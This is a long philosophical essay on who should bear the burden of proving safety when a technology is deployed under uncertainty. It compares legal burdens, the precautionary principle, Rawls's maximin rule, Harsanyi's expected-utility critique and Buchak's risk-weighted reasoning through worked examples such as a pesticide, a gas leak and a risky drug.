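# The burden of proof for safety when powerful technology is deployed under uncertainty

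## What a burden of proof is in a decision to deploy

A burden of proof is a rule that the party carrying it loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, which have to end in a verdict even if the facts remain unclear. Regulators need it for much the same reason, since they often have to decide whether people may use a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

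Suppose a company applies to sell a new pesticide. Two animal studies found nothing alarming, a third found somewhat more tumors than chance would easily explain, and nobody has followed exposed farm workers for more than a few years. The regulator can ask for more research, but that keeps the pesticide off the market in the meantime. Given the same evidence, the regulator rejects the application if the company has the burden of proof and approves it if the company's critics do.

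### The parts of the rule

A complete rule for the pesticide has five parts. The *bearer* is the party that loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. It is either the developer (whoever builds the technology or proposes to deploy it) or those who want the technology restricted. The *trigger* is what somebody must show about a possible harm before anyone has to prove safety. Without a trigger, the company would have to answer every imaginable fear. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. The *default* is whether, until the burden is met, the technology may be used freely, with restrictions or not at all. The *judge* decides whether the evidence meets the standard, and can be an agency, a court or sometimes the developer itself.

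The slogan that developers should bear the burden of proof specifies only who must prove safety. One company might have to show that its product is more likely safe than not, and be allowed to sell it in the meantime. Another might have to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt before the first sale. Both bear a burden of proof, but the second company's is far heavier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a survey of the field, recommends asking what someone has to prove, and with what kind of evidence, instead of talking about "shifting" the burden. It adds that proposals usually require developers to prove safety up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty as is often assumed.

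Lawyers further divide the burden of proof into the *burden of production*, which is the duty to bring forward evidence, and the *burden of persuasion*, which is the risk of losing if the judge remains unconvinced at the end. Prakken and Sartor explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that the standard for production is low, sometimes no more than a "scintilla" of evidence. In a common law trial, the judge checks whether that standard is met before the jury considers the issue, and the jury applies the burden of persuasion only once all the evidence is in.

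The two burdens can fall on opposite sides. In a murder trial, the prosecution has to prove the killing and the intent, but it need not anticipate every defense. A defendant who pleads self-defense must bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that there was no self-defense. Prakken and Sartor add a "tactical" burden, which no law assigns. It falls on a party that would probably lose if the hearing stopped now and so needs to find more evidence. It can shift between the parties many times while the burden of persuasion stays where it was.

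A decision about a technology can have the same structure as the murder trial. The pesticide's critics might first have to produce some evidence of serious harm. This trigger is a burden of production. The company would then have to persuade the regulator that the product is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal, in which opponents supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents supply the information needed for approval.

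The burden of proof is separate from who pays for the evidence. Taxpayers could fund toxicology tests at a public laboratory, and the company could still lose if the results were ambiguous. The law could also make the company pay for every study but require the agency to prove harm.

### Two kinds of not knowing and two kinds of mistake

Decision theorists call a situation one of risk when the person choosing knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and one of uncertainty when the person knows only what the outcomes might be. An insurer pricing car insurance is close to a situation of risk. A regulator assessing a chemical with an unfamiliar effect on the body is closer to uncertainty, though seldom completely ignorant of the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people typically have some sense of the likelihoods, but one too vague to turn into meaningful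 numbers.

A regulator can make two mistakes: rejecting a safe technology or accepting an unsafe one. Which one statisticians call a type I error depends on the "null hypothesis", the starting assumption that a test tries to overturn. If the null hypothesis is that the technology is safe, rejecting a safe technology is a type I error and accepting an unsafe one is a type II error. Writers on technology policy call the chance of the first *producer risk* and the chance of the second *public risk*. These names are a little unfair, since farmers and consumers also lose when a regulator rejects a safe and useful pesticide.

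The labels are easy to reverse. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) quotes the economist Talbot Page's warning that wrongly accepting a dangerous chemical is far worse than wrongly rejecting a harmless one. In the quotation, accepting a dangerous chemical is a type I error, but in the paper's next paragraph type I means overregulation, as it does under the convention above.

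An ordinary significance test guards against one of the two mistakes more than the other, so the choice of null hypothesis matters in practice. In Adelman's pesticide example, researchers assume that the product is harmless. They give up that assumption only if a harmless pesticide would produce data like theirs less than 5 percent or 1 percent of the time, the conventional thresholds. This keeps type I errors rare but does nothing comparable for type II errors, and for a fixed amount of data, lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. A study may find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one. A regulator who reads "no significant effect" as "safe" has therefore put the burden of proof on the critics, perhaps without noticing.

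Adelman proposes "equivalence testing", which reverses the starting assumption by presuming harm unless the data show otherwise. He also warns against treating the significance level as a standard of proof. A result that is significant at the 5 percent level means that data like these would be unusual if the pesticide were harmless, not that the pesticide is harmful with 95 percent probability.

### Rio and Wingspread

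Much of the argument about burdens of proof for technology is framed in terms of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats before science has confirmed them. The standard references are two short texts from the 1990s. A conference of states adopted the first, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy organization, convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators to write the second, the statement in its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

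| Part of the rule | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | No mention | The proponent of the activity |
| Trigger | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm to health or the environment |
| Standard | Action does not require full certainty of harm; nothing on proof of safety | Action does not require full proof of cause and effect; nothing on proof of safety |
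| Default | No postponement of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, including no action |
| Judge | States, according to their capabilities | An open and democratic process that includes the people affected |

Only the Wingspread statement moves the burden to the proponent. A government can comply with Principle 15 and still require its own agency to prove that a product is harmful, as long as it does not require complete certainty. In the commentary accompanying the Wingspread statement, SEHN complains that existing policy gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims to prove what injured them. The Wingspread statement also covers threats of harm that is neither serious nor irreversible, which Principle 15 does not. Neither text sets a standard for proof of safety, so even a government that adopted the Wingspread wording would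 have to set one itself, and the outcome of most applications would depend on it.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. They argue that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version defeats itself, since precautions carry dangers of their own. Whether the second objection, called the paralysis objection, succeeds depends on how one specifies the trigger and the default. The triviality objection seems hasty. Regulators left asbestos in use for lack of proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A rule against that kind of delay has some content, even if nobody would openly defend the delay.

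### What a burden does when nobody knows the odds

The legal theorist Lawrence Solum's *You Prove It! Why Should I?* starts with an ordinary negligence trial, in which the plaintiff must show that the defendant probably caused the injury. If the jurors are certain either way, the burden of proof plays no part. If the evidence is completely uninformative, the burden decides the case and the plaintiff loses. In between, the outcome depends on the standard of proof, and the plaintiff loses if the jurors think the chance that the defendant caused the injury is 50% or less.

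Solum then separates risk from what he calls ignorance, which is uncertainty in the sense used above. His example is a choice between ice cream and celery. Celery is worth 2 units of satisfaction either way, while ice cream is worth 5 if it is just right and 1 if it is too cold. At even odds, ice cream is the better choice because its expected value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Without the odds, one cannot calculate an expected value. One could treat the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how one counts them. Adding "almost too cold" to the list lowers the probability of "too cold" from a half to a third. One could instead choose celery because it has the best worst case (the maximin rule), or ice cream because it has the best best case. Solum finds no conclusive argument for any of these as a general rule.

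Two invented court cases show how the distinction applies to burdens of proof. In the first, a woman has left everything to one of her two sons, and a servant sees one of them, Tom, read the will and burn it. Without a will, the brothers share equally. Tom is unlikely to have burned a will that favored him, so the court can infer that it probably favored his brother and require Tom to prove otherwise. This burden is based on what probably happened, and it makes a correct decision more likely.

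In the second case, a manufacturer called Acme shreds its files a few days before a competitor sues it. Acme routinely shreds such files every two years, so the court can't infer anything about their contents from the shredding. Acme will probably lose if the court presumes that the files were damaging, and the competitor will probably lose if it has to prove that they were. Nobody can say which presumption would produce more mistakes. "Someone must win and someone must lose," Solum writes, so the court has to choose on other grounds. It might want to discourage the destruction of evidence, or think it fairer for the company that shredded the files to bear the consequences.

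When the probability of harm from a technology really is unknown, neither the developer nor the critic can claim that putting the burden on the other would make the regulator right more often. An argument for burdening the developer has to rest instead on how bad each mistake would be, what is fair to the people exposed, or what conduct the rule encourages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that developers who must show that a product is safe have a reason to study it, while a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" can make it convenient not to look for harm. Most real applications fall between the cases of the burned will and the shredded files, so accuracy will usually matter too.

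### Whether one side should carry more of the burden

Some philosophers doubt that uneven burdens of proof are legitimate in most inquiries. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) argues that people who only want to know what is true should hold every view to the same standard. It uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterial cause, and a medical society rejected Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. A double-blind trial confirmed the bacterium's role in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. In Dare and Kingsbury's view, the profession had made the acid theory a default and put too heavy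 a burden on its rival.

Courts may distribute the burden unevenly because truth is not their main aim. Dare and Kingsbury cite a New Zealand judge who dismissed a marijuana charge because the search was unreasonable, even though the police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket. They argue that concern for safety can also justify an uneven burden. In their example, a homeowner who offers a handyman a ladder for cleaning the gutters has to show that the ladder is safe, because it is better to leave a hundred gutters uncleaned than to have one cleaner fall.

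That ratio implies a standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the ladder is safe, and suppose one fall is as bad as a hundred uncleaned gutters. Climbing is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 100 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 100/101, or about 99 percent. A handyman who is only 90 percent sure of the ladder should not climb it, even though he believes it will hold.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) tries to reconcile this view with the more common one that uneven burdens are everywhere. It distinguishes an *attitudinal* burden, the requirement to have enough evidence for a position, from a *dialectical* burden, the requirement to present that evidence to others. In a pure search for truth, the attitudinal burden is even, since evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.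 The dialectical burden is often uneven even there, because people don't have time to argue for every claim. For example, someone who announces cold fusion owes the audience an argument that someone who mentions the extinction of the dinosaurs does not.

The attitudinal burden can also be uneven when the question is what to do. Aijaz and colleagues include the claim that a building site is safe to visit among their opening examples of alleged unevenness, and they develop the point with the example of the ladder. The burden falls on the claim that the ladder is safe because wrongly judging it safe may lead to a death, while wrongly judging it unsafe only leaves a gutter uncleaned. They contrast this with a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. A wrong turn is equally bad in either direction, so the driver needs no more evidence for going left than for going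 right.

Much of the disagreement about particular technologies is about which of these two situations the regulator is in. A new food coloring looks like the ladder, because people lose little by doing without it. A drug for a disease that kills most patients may be closer to the fork, because patients also die if the regulator wrongly withholds it. The account relies on expected utility, which requires probabilities. When those are unknown, a regulator can use the account to judge which mistake is worse, but not to decide how much doubt is too much.

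The two papers largely agree that the burden of proof may be uneven in decisions about safety. It is less clear whether it should also be uneven in the science behind those decisions. A regulator can refuse a permit without believing that the product is dangerous, just as a court can acquit without believing that the defendant is innocent. The same distinction between decision and belief applies to the ulcer case. Dare and Kingsbury concede that the existing acid treatments healed about 95 percent of patients, by one critic's figures, and that the first antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. Doctors therefore had some reason to delay changing their prescriptions, even if this gave them no reason to delay changing their beliefs about ulcers.

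Some critics of precaution argue roughly that scientists should weigh evidence even-handedly and leave all the caution to the decision, because scientists who systematically discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. Steel doubts that the science and the decision can be separated so cleanly. Deciding how much evidence is enough to call a technology safe already involves judging how bad needless regulation would be compared with harm. A toxicologist who reports "no evidence of harm" has applied a threshold of this kind, and the regulator who relies on the report needs to know what it was.

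## Rawls's maximin rule as a reason to put the burden on the developer

A regulator who does not know how likely a technology is to cause a disaster could use the maximin rule. The regulator would compare the worst possible outcomes with and without the technology, and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad.

Maximin seems a natural starting point for arguing that developers should have to prove safety, but the argument needs several further premises because the rule does not assign a burden of proof to anyone. Rawls, its best-known defender, also attached strict conditions to its use.

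### The rule and its conditions

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of the outcome if someone chooses option *a* and the world is in state *s*. The value of *a*'s worst outcome is min *u*(*a*, *s*), taken over all states *s*. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the greatest minimum. Someone who follows it needs no probabilities and only has to rank the outcomes, not measure how far apart they are.

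Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates the maximin rule with three decisions, each of which has a different result in each of three possible circumstances. The first decision loses $700, gains $800 or gains $1,200. The second loses $800, gains $700 or gains $1,400, and the third gains $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500. The third also has the highest expected value if the circumstances are equally likely. But if the third circumstance has an 80 percent chance and the others 10 percent each, the second decision is worth $1,110 on average and the third only $750, and maximin still selects the third.

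Rawls meant the maximin rule for a much larger choice, that of the principles of justice for a whole society. He imagines people making this choice without knowing what position they will have in the society, a situation he calls the original position. He argues that they would protect the basic liberties first and then accept only inequalities that benefit the least advantaged. He says a person would pick these same principles if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

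He did not think that people should generally decide this way, and he calls maximin unsuitable as a general guide to choices under uncertainty. Three features of a situation make it plausible:

- Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

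The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Rawls gives a counterexample to applying the rule without them. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always recommends the second, because 1/*n* is more than 0. That may be reasonable when *n* is 2, but when *n* is 1,000 it means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls answers that his principles of justice are not meant for such abstract possibilities, which he thinks cannot arise in a real society. A regulator can't rely on that answer, because some technologies do offer a very large benefit in exchange for a slightly worse worst case.

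The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to environmental policy in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's opening example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take B. Gardiner thinks climate change has the same structure because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the large cost of stabilizing emissions.

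Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes considered must be realistic. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) recounts an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson that shows why Gardiner needs this condition. If the bare possibility of catastrophe justified a precaution, it would also justify avoiding that precaution, since any measure might conceivably lead to catastrophe in the long run. Pascal's argument for believing in God to avoid eternal suffering has the same weakness, because for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

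The realism condition is in tension with the condition that the odds are unknown. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a very low probability. Gardiner's conditions therefore apply when people know enough to take a threat seriously but not enough to estimate its probability. Regulators are often in that position. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) cites estimates of how much a lifetime of normal saccharin consumption would increase bladder cancer. The highest estimate was about ten million times the lowest.

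These conditions may not capture precaution in general. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, uses practices from navigation to argue that no single decision rule can. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer would need only the narrower claim that maximin is a sound rule where the conditions hold.

### Harsanyi's case for expected utility

The choice of decision rule can decide a policy even when nobody disputes the science. Shrader-Frechette describes two American assessments of nuclear power that agreed on the probability and consequences of accidents. The Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation compared expected utilities and recommended nuclear power, while the Union of Concerned Scientists followed maximin and recommended against it.

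The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. The one in New York is tedious and badly paid. The one in Chicago is excellent but requires a flight the next day, and the plane might crash. If staying carries no risk of death, maximin recommends the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the job in Chicago. A person who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi objected that maximin lets the worst possible outcome control a decision, however unlikely that outcome is.

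Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first bet, you are acting as though the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you choose the second, at most an even chance. Likewise, people who follow maximin act as though the worst outcome were almost certain. Harsanyi sees no justification for such an extreme assumption. He would have people in the original position assume an equal chance of ending up in each place in society, which leads them to choose the society with the highest average utility.

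Shrader-Frechette's most effective reply is that the job example involves risk, not uncertainty. Harsanyi describes the crash as highly unlikely, so the traveler has a usable probability and Rawls's first condition isn't met. The second isn't met either, because the traveler cares a great deal about the better job. The example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, which Rawls had already rejected, but not the rule restricted to cases that meet his conditions.

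Some of her other replies give maximin less support. She objects that driving is more dangerous than flying, so a plane crash is not a believable worst case. But if the New Yorker could also die on the road, the two jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. She also says a shopper can reasonably avoid pesticide-treated vegetables when untreated ones cost hardly more, even if the chance of cancer is very small. That is true, but a shopper who compared expected utilities might well do the same.

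Her distinction between chosen and imposed dangers is more important. The traveler accepts the flight, whereas people who live near a gas terminal usually have no say in where the company builds it. A rule that is sensible for risking one's own life may be unfair when the lives at risk are other people's. This is a good reason to treat public decisions differently, but it concerns consent and would apply even if everyone knew the odds.

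Shrader-Frechette is also right that we should not simply assume equal odds when the real odds are unknown. In her example, continuing to use nuclear power has a value of 250 if reactor operators are careful and −200 if they are careless. Giving it up has a value of 30 if they are careful and 10 if they are careless. At even odds, continuing scores 25 and giving it up scores 20. If the chance of carelessness is really 60 percent, continuing scores −20 and giving it up scores 18. The recommendation changes once that chance passes about 51 percent, so it can depend entirely on the assumption of even odds. But maximin ignores the odds altogether, so it would recommend giving up nuclear power even if the chance of carelessness were only 10 percent, when continuing would score 205 and giving it up 28.

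Sunstein replies to the point about election bets that one can also infer probabilities from the behavior of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strange noises. It doesn't follow that the dogs never face uncertainty, since a choice may fit a probability that nobody has evidence for. Harsanyi's argument does show that maximin amounts to betting heavily on the worst case, and that such a bet needs a justification, which Rawls's conditions are meant to provide.

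### The gas leak

Harsanyi claims that wherever maximin and expected-utility maximization give substantially different advice, maximin's is worse. Shrader-Frechette answers with a hypothetical case. The night foreman at a chemical plant finds a leak in a canister of toxic gas and calls a repair crew, which has half an hour to fix it. He must decide whether to warn the sheriff, who would evacuate the neighborhood.

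If the foreman warns the sheriff, nobody dies, but if the repair fails, he and his five crew members lose their jobs because of the bad publicity. If he says nothing and the repair succeeds, each of the six receives a $25,000 bonus for avoiding a panic. If it fails, ten residents of a nearby nursing home die and the six workers still lose their jobs. The foreman treats success and failure as equally likely and scores the outcomes as follows.

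| | Repair succeeds | Repair fails | Average at equal odds | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the sheriff | 16 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Say nothing | 38 | −16 | 11 | −16 |

Expected utility favors silence by one point, while maximin favors the warning. Shrader-Frechette concludes that maximin gives the better recommendation because federal regulations require the warning, the company promised it to the town in its lease, and the residents have a right to know about the danger.

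None of these reasons depends on maximin. Suppose evacuating frail people at night could kill even more of them, so that the worst result of a warning is −20. Under maximin, the foreman should now stay silent, but the regulations, the lease and the right to know are still reasons to warn. Or suppose the six workers own the plant, nobody else lives nearby, and the scores stand for the workers' own money. The worst results are again 4 and −16, but it is no longer obvious that the workers should choose the option with the better worst result. The judgment that the foreman ought to warn the sheriff therefore depends on his duty to the residents.

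The scores are also odd. Silence scores 22 points more than a warning if the repair succeeds, because of the bonus and because nobody is frightened, but only 20 points less if the repair fails, when it leads to ten deaths. The foreman has therefore given the bonuses and a quiet night more weight than ten lives. Shrader-Frechette anticipates the objection that he is merely selfish, and replies that he may sincerely want to prevent a panic or may be unable to place other people's lives on a common scale. Harsanyi could still say that moral judgments must give equal weight to everyone's interests, which the foreman has not done. If silence followed by failure scored −160 instead of −16, expected utility would recommend the warning unless the chance of a successful repair were above about 88 percent. The case is better evidence that people exposed to a danger have claims of their own than that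 maximin is the right rule.

### Two foundations for worst-case reasoning

A regulator can give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the good ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows this, which she explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) with a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure in either career 0. The chance of success is 99 percent in law and 10 percent in music. The expected utilities are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so an expected-utility maximizer would slightly prefer music.

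Buchak thinks it is also reasonable to play safe. A cautious person might weight the better outcome by the square of its probability, which gives weights of 0.98 for law and 0.1 for music. This person would prefer law school even if success in music were worth 90. But someone with a 98 percent chance of succeeding in music would be unreasonably cautious to choose law.

The same weighting solves the foreman's problem, even with his odd scores. Each option's value is its worst result plus the possible improvement multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability. Warning the sheriff scores 4 + 0.5² × 12 = 7, and saying nothing scores −16 + 0.5² × 54 = −2.5. A cautious foreman therefore warns the sheriff without treating the worst case as the only one that matters.

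Buchak argues that when we choose for other people and do not know their attitude to risk, we should presume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She applies this to future generations and concludes that people today should accept very burdensome limits on their activities even if the probability of climate disaster is fairly small. The principle is also relevant to other technologies, where a developer who is willing to take a risk cannot assume that the people exposed to it are willing too.

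Attitudes to risk matter most in choices that people make only once. Buchak compares a coin toss for $10 or nothing with a certain $4. People may reasonably differ over a single toss, but over a long series almost everyone should prefer the tosses, which will average very close to $5 each. An agency that approves hundreds of minor products a year faces something like the long series, while a government deciding on a technology that could do irreversible damage everywhere faces a single toss.

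Buchak's later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if they were unfavorable. The other is risk avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are precise. Buchak considers risk avoidance the better foundation for both Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that matter to their supporters.

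The distinction affects what a developer has to prove. Suppose a battery maker runs a large trial and establishes that one battery in a million will cause a fatal fire. If the only reason for caution was that nobody knew the odds, the trial has removed it, and the regulator can compare expected benefits and harms. If the reason was risk avoidance, the company still has to show that the benefits are large enough when the deaths are given more weight than their probability alone would give them. Rawls's conditions contain elements of both reasons, since he requires unknown odds as well as outcomes that people could hardly accept.

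### The satisfactory minimum and Sunstein's objections

Rawls's most contested condition is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since most people who have enough would still like more. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, defends the argument against critics who find the idea of the minimum too vague or think it depends on unrealistic assumptions about diminishing value. Kaufman thinks these critics misunderstand the minimum, which is neither a certain level of primary goods (the income, opportunities and other things people need whatever their aims) nor something the difference principle supplies.

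Rawls himself gives most weight to the basic liberties. He argues that people in the original position would not risk them for a chance of greater wealth, and he calls this argument practically decisive if it succeeds. On that reading, people may well want more money and still meet the condition, as long as they already have something they would not risk to get it.

Aldred (2013), as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A product could then be worth billions and still offer "little" in the sense Rawls's condition requires, which makes the condition easier to meet. The proposal doesn't help if both options have an outcome of this kind. It may also face a formal problem, because the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary principles conflict with plausible requirements on rational choice, and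 *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases in which values cannot be compared.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, doubts that the condition holds in most real disputes. He defends maximin against economists who have said that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it, or that uncertainty does not exist because people always act on some probability. He thinks both complaints assume away the cases the rule was meant for. But he also thinks the rule is close to trivial where avoiding a catastrophe costs almost nothing, and that Rawls's argument no longer supports it where avoiding one costs a great deal. Pure uncertainty is also rare, since regulators can often say at least that the probability of a catastrophe lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent.

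His examples show that whether maximin makes sense depends heavily on the size of the stakes. Suppose a new technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Under maximin, the country would ban it, even though it could easily absorb the loss. Or suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser disasters, some of them with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it spends everything on the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the disasters that are likely to happen.

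Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities, but they have to judge how far apart the outcomes are, so they lose maximin's advantage of needing only a ranking. Sunstein also cites experiments in which most people choosing a rule for distributing goods rejected both maximizing the average and Rawls's difference principle. They preferred to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A regulator with that attitude would guard against outcomes below the minimum and otherwise pursue the benefits.

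He treats artificial intelligence as a possible case of genuine uncertainty. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and thinks nobody has a basis for an answer. But eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. So he accepts, at least provisionally, that AI meets Rawls's first condition, but not that it meets the second. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

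### From a ranking to a burden of proof

Suppose a regulator accepts maximin for a particular case and finds that the worst outcome of withholding the technology is less bad than the worst outcome of deploying it. This ranks the two options but does not settle who has to prove anything. Turner and Hartzell make a similar point about the Wingspread statement, whose call for precautionary measures does not logically imply that the proponent carries the burden of proof.

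Shrader-Frechette does connect caution with a burden of proof, but her argument starts from equality and would work without maximin. She argues that unequal treatment needs a defense and equal treatment does not, so the burden falls on anyone who wants to expose a minority to greater danger than others. She adds that they can hardly meet that burden under uncertainty, because the facts that might justify the inequality are unknown.

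An argument from maximin itself needs something like the following premises:

1. The worst outcome of withholding the technology is acceptable.
2. Deploying it has a realistic outcome that people could hardly accept.
3. Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for that outcome.
4. Deployment offers little that people would care about beyond what they already have.
5. When all of this is true, the regulator should follow maximin.
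6. When it remains unclear whether all of this is true, the regulator should proceed as if it were.

The first five premises imply that, on the present evidence, the technology should be withheld. This gives the developer what Prakken and Sartor call a tactical burden to find better evidence. The sixth premise turns this into a burden of persuasion, because it means the developer loses if the argument about the other premises ends in doubt. The developer can bear this burden even if critics must first produce some evidence that the feared outcome is realistic.

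One can defend the sixth premise by applying maximin again, this time to the regulator's own mistakes. Suppose the regulator doubts whether the probabilities are trustworthy. Wrongly trusting them may lead to disaster, whereas people lose little if the regulator wrongly distrusts them and withholds the technology, because by the fourth premise they had little to gain. The doubt should therefore count against deployment.

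This defense fails if the doubt is about the fourth premise. When the benefits might be enormous, wrongly withholding the technology could also be a disaster, and maximin gives no reason to resolve the doubt against the developer. There may be other reasons to make developers prove the benefits, such as their better access to the facts. But a regulator who cites maximin alone must first show that the public can do without the technology.

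To meet the burden, a developer must show that one of the first four premises is false. It could show that the feared outcome is unrealistic or tolerable, that good probabilities exist, that going without the technology could be just as terrible, or that the benefits matter a great deal. Showing any of these removes maximin as a reason to withhold the technology, but does not by itself justify approval. For example, a headache remedy that destroys the liver in 30 percent of patients has well-known odds, but a regulator who compared expected benefits and harms would still reject it.

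The argument also leaves partly open what the default is and who carries the burden. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the damage and repairing it afterwards. A regulator who also considers restricted use may find that its worst outcome is no worse than that of a ban. If people already depend on the technology, the option to examine is withdrawal, which can also have a bad worst outcome. The burden falls on whoever wants the technology deployed, which could be a company, a patients' group or a ministry.

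### A convenience and a cure

A hypothetical spray keeps rain off car windshields. Chemists find that its main ingredient does not break down in water and closely resembles a compound that harms unborn children, but nobody can estimate the probability that the spray harms them too. Without the spray, drivers use their wipers. All four factual premises seem to hold. The manufacturer can try to meet the burden of proof by showing that the ingredient never reaches drinking water, or that exposed animals have healthy offspring over several generations, but not by showing that drivers like the product. If the studies are inconclusive, the spray stays off the market.

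Maximin makes a practical difference here, even if few people would dispute its advice once they saw the choice laid out, because a regulator who presumed safety until someone proved harm would approve the spray on the same studies. Sunstein might still call this result trivial, since drivers give up almost nothing.

The case is different for a drug that treats a fatal disease. Suppose that untreated patients live for a few more months, while the drug either cures them or kills them within days, and nobody knows the odds. If immediate death scores 0, a few months of life 1 and a cure 100, the result is always 1 without the drug and either 0 or 100 with it. Under maximin, the drug should be withheld to avoid losing a single point, as in Rawls's counterexample with a large *n*. The fourth premise is false because patients care a great deal about a cure. The first is also doubtful, since death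 within a few months is hardly a satisfactory minimum.

Some decision theorists prefer the *minimax regret* rule, which takes account of missed benefits. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The greatest possible regret is 99 for withholding the drug and 1 for giving it, so the rule selects giving the drug.

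Minimax regret is not always the more cautious rule, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if it is treated. Minimax regret recommends treatment, because the greatest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone.

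A regulator may still ask the drug's maker for evidence, because sick people are easily sold worthless cures and cannot test a drug themselves. This argument rests on honesty and information rather than on the worst case. Buchak's presumption of caution is also weaker here, since it applies when nobody knows the attitudes of the people affected, and patients can say whether they want to take the chance.

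The problem is harder if the treatment endangers other people, for example because it uses a live virus that might spread to those who are not ill. The patients have much to gain and little to lose. Healthy people already have a satisfactory minimum and would not benefit from the treatment, so for them the case resembles the windshield spray. Rawls's conditions describe what one person would accept for himself, so the regulator cannot use them to decide which group to put first.

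## What is owed to the people who would be worst off

A regulator deciding on the live-virus treatment would have to weigh the patients' interests against those of healthy people even if it knew every probability exactly.

Many technologies help most people and harm a few. The developer can truthfully say that people gain on average, but those who are harmed can reply that the average does not describe them. If they are entitled to an answer, proving an average gain is not enough.

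### The worst outcome and the worst-off person

Rawls's difference principle compares people, whereas the maximin rule compares the possible outcomes of a choice. The principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Economists call it the "maximin equity criterion", which makes it easy to confuse with the maximin rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that they are "two very different things" and offered reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule.

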